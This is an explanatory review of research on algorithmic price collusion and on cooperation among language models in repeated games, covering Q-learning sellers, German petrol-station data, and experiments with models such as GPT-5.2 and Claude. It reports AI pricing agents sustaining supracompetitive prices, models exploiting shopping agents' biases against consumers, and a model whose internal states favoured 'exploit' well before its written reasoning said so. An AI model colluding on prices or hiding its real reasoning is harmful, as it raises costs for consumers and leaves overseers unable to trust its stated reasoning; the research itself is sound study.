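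The discount factor is 0.95. In the main experiment, the learning rate is 0.15 and the probability of choosing a random price in round t is e^(−0.000004t). This probability falls to two thirds after 100,000 rounds and to less than 2 percent after a million. A run ends when neither algorithm has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

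Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Δ averaged 85 percent across 1,000 runs of the main experiment, so each seller earned about 44 percent more than in the Nash equilibrium. Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

These algorithms are naive learners, which usually defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but like the Q-learners that Ding and colleagues found to cooperate, they learn slowly and give weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.35, Δ dropped to 16 percent. Algorithms that could not observe past prices also gained little. Both controls came close to competitive pricing, because a Δ of up to 12 percent can arise just from the exact Nash price not being among the 15 available.

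### What happens after a forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues made one algorithm undercut the other for one round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round. Both algorithms then followed their learned strategies. The other algorithm cut its price in the next round, and the two prices gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds.

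For example, in runs where both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78 and one then deviated, the other responded by charging about 1.54. This punishment is fairly mild, since 1.54 is still above the Nash price. Even so, the deviation was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the deviating seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average.

The algorithms never learned permanent punishment because, as Calvano and colleagues explain, random exploration would soon have triggered it. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. They argue that this pattern makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain as a simple drift back to earlier prices.

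In about half the runs, the strategies were in Nash equilibrium at the prices the sellers actually charged, but they were rarely subgame perfect.

### High prices can come from incomplete learning

Critics have offered another explanation. If a low price happens to do badly while the rival is experimenting, a Q-learner may avoid that price and never find out that it has since become profitable. Den Boer and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin suggest insufficient exploration is one cause of "seemingly collusive outcomes". Den Boer and colleagues also report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes obtained competitive prices when algorithms took into account what other prices would have earned.

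Calvano and colleagues' results address part of this criticism. Within the range they tested, more exploration tended to raise Δ and made equilibrium play more common. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes work in which enough exploration eliminated collusion. The two findings are compatible if exploration helps collusion develop but must eventually fade, because an algorithm cannot benefit from rewarding or punishing a rival whose prices are mostly random.

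Den Boer and colleagues calculated when this changes in a version with only the Nash and monopoly prices. With a discount factor of 0.95, trigger strategies become an equilibrium once fewer than 52 percent of prices are random, and win-stay, lose-shift becomes one once fewer than 29 percent are. In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent ended with trigger strategies, and 3.6 percent always charged the Nash price. The remaining pairs, about 53 percent, were not in equilibrium.

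Yet both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time, so pairs outside the two punishing equilibria accounted for at least 30 of those percentage points. Some of these pairs may still have learned to punish, because Den Boer and colleagues require best replies in every state, which would exclude two tit-for-tat players.

### What the forced-deviation test can miss

Den Boer and colleagues also give an example in which the sellers pass the test without being in equilibrium. Suppose sellers A and B both charge the high price unless one of these rules applies:

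- A charges the low price if, in the last round, A's price was low and B's was high.
- B charges the low price if, in the last round, A's price was low and B's was high.

If A is forced to undercut, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Undercutting lowers A's total discounted profit if the discount factor is above 0.27, so B appears to have punished A. But A has no rule for responding when B undercuts, so B could charge the low price in every round and earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.338. Forcing B to deviate would reveal this, but with 15 prices there are far more deviations to test.

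Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price increases also trigger price wars. The algorithms can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from them. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium strategy may behave this way, but it differs from how human cartels are usually thought to work.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They then froze the learned strategies and ran several tests on them. In their price index, 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

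| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One seller undercuts for one round | The other cuts its price in 1,013 pairs, and the deviation is unprofitable in 946 |
| One seller raises its price to the monopoly level for one round | The other cuts its price in 960 pairs |
| One seller follows the most profitable plan against its partner | It gains 17.5 percent on average |
| A seller faces a trigger player that starts by cooperating | 1,577 of 2,048 sellers undercut it within four rounds |
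| Sellers from different training runs meet | The price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |

The first result confirms the original finding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso obtained the third by calculating the best strategy against each frozen partner, allowing for repeated deviations. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have earned more. The punishment therefore deters a single price cut, but usually not a well-chosen series of price changes. The sellers keep prices high because they no longer experiment and never discover the better plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this is a self-confirming equilibrium.

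This seems to conflict with the original study, where the algorithms lost only 0.2 percent on average by not playing best replies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned strategy. If they are right, the two results are consistent. They trained their algorithms for a fixed two million rounds, whereas the original study trained them until the strategies were stable. When they trained five pairs until stable, the average gain from the best plan was still 10.4 percent.

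In 914 pairs, the sellers eventually return to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, whichever of the 225 states they start in. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a return to high prices after a forced cut is therefore no evidence of punishment. But two win-stay, lose-shift players do punish, and they also return to cooperation from every state. The profitable deviations are stronger evidence against deterrent punishment, which would have made them unprofitable.

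Calvano and his co-authors defended their interpretation in later work. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that work classifies the learned prices as genuine collusion because of how the algorithms respond to price cuts and because of the effect of the discount factor. It contrasts them with "spurious" high prices that arise when algorithms start with overly optimistic estimates of future profit. By that standard, the evidence supports the claim that the sellers punish a single price cut, but it does not show that they are in an equilibrium that a better-informed rival could not exploit.

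### New partners and other algorithms

Calvano and colleagues had already tested whether algorithms could collude with unfamiliar partners. When they paired sellers from different runs, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 percent. The sellers were still learning, though, and in less than a tenth of the original training time Δ rose again to somewhat below its earlier level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's frozen sellers could not recover in this way. Pairing sellers that had learned to charge the same price did not help either, and their index averaged 0.138. They had not learned a shared way to return to that price, because each had learned to respond to the situations its original partner created, and a new partner created different ones.

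Den Boer and colleagues question whether a firm would use such an algorithm. Learning takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, but with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 rounds contributes less than 0.1 percent of a seller's total discounted profit. The algorithm chooses its price at random in more than 164 of those 165 rounds, on average. It still earns more than the Nash profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the Nash price.

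A firm that changes its prices often would have a discount factor much closer to 1. With daily price changes and an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent, the factor would be about 0.9999. About 84,500 rounds would then matter, which is still too few for the algorithms to finish learning.

A rival could also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, which ignores the rival's prices and gradually favours the prices that have earned it the most. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each gained 49 percent of the difference between Nash and monopoly profit over the rounds that matter. When one seller switched to Exp3, it gained 62 percent and the remaining Q-learner only 26 percent. With a discount factor of 0.95, switching made almost no difference.

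The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that the sellers are effectively committed to using the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment, and that this commitment itself suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It argues that authorities have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that firms use to carry out a cartel agreement or design with collusive intent.

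Faster algorithms could weaken the objection about time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, using strategies that were best replies to each other, but only in some runs. These algorithms also cannot learn to collude while their rival sets prices at random.

### High prices without threats

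Sellers may not need punishment to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) consider two sellers that choose their algorithms in turn. The first chooses a *no-regret* algorithm, which is consistent in Loftin and colleagues' sense, meaning that no single price would have done much better against the rival's actual prices. Exp3 is designed to have this property. The second then chooses a strategy that maximises its own profit.

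Prices end up above the competitive level as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. This holds even if the second seller's strategy never responds to the first seller and so cannot contain a threat.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose buyers always choose the cheaper seller and will pay up to 10, and production costs nothing. If A and B keep undercutting each other, the price falls almost to zero. Now suppose that B instead draws a random price between 0 and 10 in every round and ignores what A does. If A charges p, it sells with probability (10 − p)/10, so its average profit is

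p × (10 − p)/10

A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge about 5, where this profit is highest. A then earns 2.5 on average and B earns 1.25, so buyers pay 3.75.

B can do better by charging 10 with probability 0.37 and otherwise drawing a lower price from a distribution chosen so that A gains nothing by cutting its own price much below 10. If A charges just under 10, each seller earns about 3.7 on average and buyers pay about 7.4.

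B follows a randomised fixed plan, and A is committed to its learning algorithm. A only needs to observe how well its own prices perform. B leaves A enough sales at high prices that A wouldn't gain by competing for the rest. B could earn more for a while by always undercutting A, but A would then learn to lower its price. A's search for profit limits what B can gain, even though nobody designed A to punish.

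Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that when both sellers choose their algorithms at the same time, some pairs of strategies without explicit threats form a Nash equilibrium and lead to prices near the monopoly level. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases, which a ban on algorithms that threaten rivals would not prevent.

### Committing to a reaction rule

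In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay treat an algorithm as a commitment to a rule for reacting to a rival's price, and let one firm update its prices faster than another. The following calculation applies this idea to the market in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, assuming that both sellers know the market fully and neither is learning.

Suppose the slow seller sets its price for a long period, and the fast seller observes that price and responds with its own most profitable price. If the slow seller charges more, the fast seller's most profitable price also rises. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if the fast seller's price stayed the same.

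| How the fast seller sets its price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the slow seller | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| By its best response to the slow seller's price | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.237 | 0.294 |
| By a binding rule to match the slow seller's price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.338 |

Both sellers earn more when one reacts to the other, even though the fast seller maximises only its own profit at each moment. In the fish war, reactions had the opposite effect, because each agent took part of whatever the other saved.

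The matching rule raises prices further, but only if it is binding. Once the slow seller has committed to the monopoly price, the fast seller could earn about 0.41 by undercutting it. If the slow seller expects this, it will charge only 1.64, and the fast seller will earn less than if it had bound itself to match.

Short commitments may also help algorithms learn to collude. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices. Each seller keeps its price for two rounds and reacts only to the rival's current price. The algorithms could reach collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices. As the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly settled into cycles in which prices were still above the competitive level.

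### Evidence from German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They measured market power by the margin, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that algorithms would be likely to cause. They counted a station as an adopter if several measures of its behaviour changed at about the same time. About 30 percent of stations had such changes within four weeks of each other, mostly in mid-2017.

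Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading because a station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margin, such as new local competition. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its individual stations. They reasoned that a brand-wide decision makes a station more likely to adopt but does not depend on conditions in its local market. For the estimate to be valid, the headquarters' decision must also affect local margins only through adoption by the stations.

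Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. This suggests that the software did more than help stations judge how much their customers would pay, since that would also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that average margins in two-station markets did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28 percent when both did.

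The difference between one and two adopters fits learned coordination, which requires two algorithms. It fits less well with the calculation above, in which a single fast seller is enough to raise both prices. But two algorithms could also raise prices by following reaction rules that their designers wrote, or by making similar mistakes. The data contain prices but not the software's instructions, so researchers cannot tell from them what the algorithms observed, whether they learned, or which partners they had trained with.

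Researchers also cannot force a station to cut its price to see whether its competitor punishes it. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say more cautiously in a summary of it that adoption "may have softened competition".

The simulations do not settle the matter either. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing. If stations changed their prices once an hour, a million rounds of learning would take 114 years. Any software that learned to coordinate within months must have learned much faster or trained before the stations began using it. The experiments with new partners suggest that collusion learned in advance may not carry over to the market.

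### Language models as sellers

Language models could avoid this long period of trial and error because they have already learned from large amounts of text, including some about markets and competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extended the study of collusion to these models.

Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. The firms had a lasting memory but could not communicate directly, and they came to specialise in different products.

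Two firms can earn more by dividing markets than by competing in all of them. Suppose there are two products, each sells at a price of 1 minus the total quantity of it offered, and production costs nothing. If both firms compete in both markets, each earns 2/9, or about 0.22, per round. If each sells only one product, different from the other's, it earns 0.25. But either firm could then also enter the other's market and earn a total of about 0.31 per round until the other responded.

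Specialisation alone therefore does not show that the firms have learned to punish. Each firm may stay out of the other's market because it expects retaliation, or because it has not considered entering. In a forced-deviation test, researchers could make one firm enter the other's market for a single round and record whether the other firm retaliates. Because these firms have a memory, researchers would also need to check whether the response changes without the record of past rounds.

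*Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) on a form of collusion between online platforms and their sellers. Each side independently learned to exploit biases in language models that shop for consumers. The two strategies reinforced each other and harmed consumers without any explicit agreement.

Most of the simulations above paired copies of the same algorithm, and Calvano and colleagues suspected that this makes coordination easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion among different language models.

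## Experiments with language models that choose round by round

Language models can play a repeated game without being trained for it. Researchers put the rules and a record of earlier rounds into a prompt and ask for the next move. The model can then base its choice on earlier rounds even though its weights never change. In these experiments, recent models defect when they meet a partner only once, and cooperate more when their payoff depends on how they treat others. The size of the increase varies widely, even between arrangements that can all sustain full cooperation in theory.

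### From forgiving models to free riders

Early language models were unusually cooperative, forgiving more and retaliating less than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to Fontana and co-authors (2025), cited by Tewolde and colleagues. Other studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason step by step before answering were less cooperative, and that some became free riders who left others to contribute to a public good.

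In Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval benchmark, reasoning no longer determined whether models cooperated. The five models from 2025 defected almost every time in single-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the sixth, GPT-4o from May 2024, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

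### Six models and four games

The other five models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They played four games.

- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier sections.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, the rules are the same as in Morri and colleagues' version, but the numbers run only from 2 to 5. Naming 5 counts as full cooperation.
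- In the *public goods game*, each of three players keeps or contributes 1, and contributions grow by half, as in Zhu and colleagues' version.
- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The second player always gains by keeping them.

The table gives the payoffs to each player. The last column applies the threshold formula for trigger strategies from the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

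| Game | All cooperate | All defect | Most a player can get by deviating alone | Smallest δ at which trigger strategies sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Public goods game | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 20 (second player) | 0.63 |

The prompts did not name the game, and they labelled the actions "A0", "A1" and so on, which made it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own total points. The model stated a probability for each action, and software drew the move using those probabilities.

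Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, including combinations with copies of the same model, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. They caution that three repetitions may be too few to draw conclusions about any single combination, and they rely on averages across many combinations.

In the repeated games, the prompt gave the chance of another round as 80 percent and showed the last three rounds. The models did not have to commit to a strategy, and the researchers did not train them for these games or partners.

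Agents that see only the last three rounds can still use a trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent defects whenever it can see a defection by either player. After one defection, both defect in the next round, and each round of defection triggers another. The punishment therefore lasts forever, even after the first defection is no longer visible.

### What each arrangement achieved

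Tewolde and colleagues compared the single-round games with versions that added one of four mechanisms. The first was repetition with the same partner. The second was reputation, in which partners change at random every round and each model sees part of its new partner's record. This record covers the partner's own past rounds and, in the fuller of two versions, also those of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. The third was a mediator that plays for the agents that delegate to it, and the fourth was a contract that moves points between players depending on their actions.

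To combine the games, the researchers rescaled the payoffs:

score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

A score of 0 therefore means universal defection, and a score of 1 means full cooperation. The scores for individual games in the table come from applying this formula to the published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
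|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

These differences are surprising given a theorem in the same work. Tewolde and colleagues prove that whenever a combination of actions would leave every player better off than an equilibrium of the single-round game, mediators and contracts can each sustain those better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller form of reputation can also do this if δ is high enough. For the simpler form of reputation, they prove only that the payoffs are possible in a Nash equilibrium. They prove the same weaker result for repetition and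 reputation when agents see only a limited number of past rounds, as in the experiment.

The theorem proves that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, but not that it is equally easy to reach. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them. The ranking in the table roughly follows how much an agent must assume about others before cooperation makes sense. Under a well-designed contract, cooperating is best whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a suitable mediator is never worse than playing directly. With repetition, cooperating is worthwhile only if the current partner will reciprocate, and with reputation, only if strangers the agent meets later read its record and reward cooperation.

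Repetition was also much less effective in two of the games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, before they had any record to react to. If each player is equally likely to be any of the six models, the chance that none of these three is present is one in four for a pair and one in eight for a group of three. In a group, players also cannot punish a free rider without withholding contributions from everyone.

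### Why reputation did worse than repetition

With reputation information, the models rarely rewarded cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. When a partner had defected in the last round, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time.

This combination can make defection spread, because an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record, as in Heller and Mohlin's model. The strategy in the theorem avoids this by labelling agents as good or bad. An agent becomes bad only if it defects when all its partners are good, so punishing a bad agent doesn't make the punisher bad. But agents need the full history to keep these labels accurate, and the models saw only three rounds.

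The models cooperated less with the fuller record, even though it should have helped them distinguish punishment from unprovoked defection. The researchers suggest that the extra information about partners' partners, or the way the prompt presented it, hindered the models more than it helped them. People also tend to judge others by simple rules that ignore such information. Unlike the models, people in an earlier experiment that Tewolde and colleagues describe tended to give more when reciprocity was indirect than when it was direct.

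The models were at least able to use reputation in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to cooperation. Out of a possible 5, their average payoffs were 4.96 with the simpler record and 4.89 with the fuller one, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism.

### Mediators and contracts that the models wrote

Here, each model proposed its own mediator or contract, whereas researchers designed the set of possible contracts in the experiments with trained agents. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes took effect for the models that chose to accept it, and the mediator's rule or the contract's payments were then binding.

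In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The share was lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals by GPT-4o and either Qwen3-30B or GPT-5.2. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Because the group needed only one winning proposal, a single capable model could often solve the problem for everyone.

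GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not always delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was the best choice and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". The simplest kind of mediator defects for everyone unless all the agents delegate, so one model that doesn't delegate can prevent the whole group from cooperating. This may be why mediators scored only 0.47 in the three-player game, where contracts scored 0.88.

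Models can gain unequally under contracts even when their average score is high. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average is very uncertain (the reported error is 0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### Selection for higher payoffs

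Users may switch from models that earn little for them to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating the shares 1,000 times. At each step, they multiplied a model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff) and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one model's average payoff stayed just 0.1 above another's, the ratio of their shares would grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, over the 1,000 steps.

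Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because it removed the models that still cooperated. With repetition, it raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99. With mediators and contracts, it raised the score to 1.00. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on the whole pool of partners rather than on a single match.

The result for repetition is the most striking because nothing enforces cooperation there. In the public goods game, Claude and the two Gemini versions each earned about 1.49 or 1.50 against the population that selection produced, which is close to the maximum for full cooperation. The three models that often began by defecting earned between 1.24 and 1.31. Selection favoured models that cooperated with each other from the start and did not let others profit from defecting.

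In this simulation, only the models' shares of the population changed, and no new model could enter. The score of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that the surviving population could resist an agent built to exploit it. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how the mechanisms would perform with agents that developers have trained or equipped for such games.

### Whether the models cooperate for the theory's reasons

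In theory, agents in a repeated game cooperate because they value future rounds. One way to test whether models cooperate for this reason is to vary how likely future rounds are, as Tewolde and colleagues did in the prisoner's dilemma. They also varied how many past rounds the models could see.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Visible rounds | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, fuller record |
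|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Cooperation under repetition hardly changed, and the small differences follow no clear direction. The researchers note that two other studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma also found that memory length or continuation probability had little effect on cooperation.

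Every δ in the test was above the threshold of 1/2, so two trigger players would have cooperated fully in all five versions. The results therefore do not establish that the models ignore the future and imitate cooperative play. A δ of 0.3 would be a better test, because permanent defection is then the only equilibrium and the theory could not explain why a model kept cooperating.

The reputation results are harder to reconcile with the theory. With the simpler record, cooperation fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as future rounds became more likely, although a good record should be more valuable when more rounds are expected. A longer visible history did not raise cooperation either, and the researchers suggest that the models handle long histories poorly.

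The models' written reasoning offers some evidence on the other side. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each explanation for 15 kinds of justification. Under all the mechanisms, the most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. With repetition and reputation, the models also often mentioned influencing their partners or whether they could trust them. In single-round games, where they defected, they almost never mentioned either. Together, the results suggest that the models respond to whether their actions have later consequences, but perhaps not to how large those consequences are. This evidence is limited because a written explanation may not match the process that produced the choice.

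### How one model reads its partner

Das and Dube (2026) looked more closely at how a model reaches its decision in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model whose internal workings can be inspected. In each game, it played 30 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, seeing up to ten previous rounds and not knowing when the game would end. Its partner followed one of five fixed rules: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, tit-for-tat or trigger. The prompt did not identify the rule. The researchers ran 50 games against each rule and did not train the model for the task.

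In each round, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of partner it had and one about what it would do. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They also removed sentences one at a time to see how much each affected what came later.

In one game against an unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth, and kept defecting until the end. In round 14, its first ten sentences restated the prompt, and it was still more likely to cooperate. It then noted that its partner had cooperated in almost every round, rechecked the record several times, and concluded that the partner had always cooperated regardless of the model's choices. Within as few as five more sentences, the probability of defection rose sharply and stayed high.

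The model had established that its partner's moves did not depend on its own, and so arrived at the usual argument for defecting against a fixed plan.

The same pattern appeared across the 50 games against unconditional cooperators. The model sometimes misjudged its partner in the early rounds and cooperated, but it usually identified the partner correctly by rounds 11 to 20 and then defected for the rest of the game. For all five kinds of partner, changes in the model's belief predicted later changes in its intended action better than the reverse. This makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that the belief guides the action.

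The model took longest to identify the partners with which cooperation pays.

| Partner's rule | Point in the reasoning at which the belief settles (median) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29 percent | Defect |
| Always cooperate | 40 percent | Defect |
| Random | 67 percent | Defect |
| Trigger | 82 percent | Cooperate, unless already triggered |
| Tit-for-tat | 88 percent | Cooperate |

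Under uncertainty, the model tended to defect. Defecting did not lower its payoff against a random partner, which it identified only about a quarter of the time, but it led trigger players to punish the model permanently. Against tit-for-tat, the model's final belief was wrong in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6 percent of those rounds, the right belief had appeared earlier in its reasoning.

Mistakes about tit-for-tat can also sustain themselves. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, the visible record looks the same whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player can only tell the two apart by cooperating and seeing how the partner responds. Das and Dube found that the model kept defecting and grew more confident that its partner always defects.

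With the payoffs from the earlier sections and δ = 0.8, such an experiment can be worthwhile even for an agent that thinks the partner is probably a defector. The agent must cooperate for two rounds, because a tit-for-tat player returns to cooperation only in the second. If the partner always defects, the agent loses 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent loses 1 in the first round and gains 1 in every later round, an expected net gain of 4 − 1 = 3. The agent should experiment if it gives tit-for-tat a probability of at least 1.8/(1.8 + 3), or 37.5 percent.

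Das and Dube also found a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone. They estimated which words the model's inner layers ranked as most likely at each point. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" was among the top candidates 605 tokens, or word fragments, before the model wrote it. They tested only one model, against partners that never learn, so larger models may identify tit-for-tat more reliably or experiment more.

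### A theorem about reasoning agents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which play between two language models that keep observing and adapting to each other eventually settles down, without any extra training. The theorem covers endlessly repeated games in which every agent sees all past actions and nothing binds the agents to their strategies.

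Each agent must start with beliefs about the others' strategies and update them by Bayes' rule as it observes play. It must eventually choose a strategy that is close to a best reply to those beliefs, though only in situations that arise. Its initial beliefs are also assumed not to rule out anything that can happen, which economists call a "grain of truth". The last assumption is that the payoffs do not belong to a class, which includes rock-paper-scissors, where learning and best replies can conflict.

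Under these conditions, for any small margin ε, there is almost surely a round after which the agents' play stays within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The main idea comes from a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer. If the agents' beliefs allow for what really happens, their forecasts of future play become accurate, so an agent that chooses a near-best reply to its forecasts is also choosing a near-best reply to what the other agents actually do.

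Kalai and Lehrer assumed agents that always choose the best reply. Language models don't, since their answers are partly random. Kang therefore considers an agent that draws one possible strategy for its partner at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays a best reply to that strategy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it assigns to the possible strategies, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

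1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best reply to its beliefs as a whole. This is the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent is 90 percent sure of one strategy and gives the rest to another, it loses at most 0.18. At 99 percent, the limit is about 0.02. The random choice therefore stops mattering as the agent becomes sure of its partner's strategy.

The theorem needs a stronger assumption for this kind of agent. The agent must choose from a finite list of strategies that includes the one its partner uses, and it must eventually rule out every listed strategy that would call for different behaviour. This is hard to satisfy when the partner is also a learner, because the partner's true strategy includes its whole learning procedure. Kang points out that even a learner's procedure is a fixed rule for turning histories into actions, but a short list of simple strategies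 may not contain it. The claim that real language models update their beliefs in roughly this way rests on other research, not on the proof.

### Why an equilibrium need not be cooperative

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and permanent defection is always an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If two agents each expect the other to defect forever, both will defect, so their forecasts come true and their play converges to an equilibrium, as the theorem predicts.

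The agents' beliefs may even be wrong, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. The model that mistook its partner's tit-for-tat for permanent defection predicted the partner's moves correctly as long as the model itself kept defecting.

Convergence to an equilibrium is also compatible with Loftin and Oliehoek's proof that no learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner. They judge a learner by whether it does as well as it could have done with the right approach from the start. An agent that triggers permanent punishment by mistake does not meet this standard, but it may still reach an equilibrium afterwards.

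Kang proves that when short-sighted agents predict only each other's next move and choose the best reply for that round, their play converges to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

### Cooperation after planning ahead

To test these predictions, Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five games, using one of three methods.

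- In the direct method, the model chose an action with its reasoning switched off.
- In the predictive method, it first predicted its partner's next move and then chose a reply.
- In the planning method, it picked a likely strategy for its partner from a list. Software then simulated several possible strategies against it and chose the most profitable.

All three methods used the same public record of past actions. Kang ran each game 20 times per method, and each run lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75 percent chance of another round after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner lost 5. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched the outcome in question.

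| Method | Any equilibrium | Cooperation, when told to expect it | Cooperation, when told to expect it but not the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Predictive | 100 percent | 0 percent | 15 percent |
| Planning | 100 percent | 99.5 percent | 72.7 percent |

The first column counts mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, so a perfect score there is little evidence of cooperation. Kang concludes that most methods reached mainly single-round equilibria in that test. For the second column, the model was prompted to expect a partner that cooperates, punishes exploitation for three rounds and then forgives. Only the planning method led to cooperation. In the third column, the models also had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations, which made cooperation less reliable.

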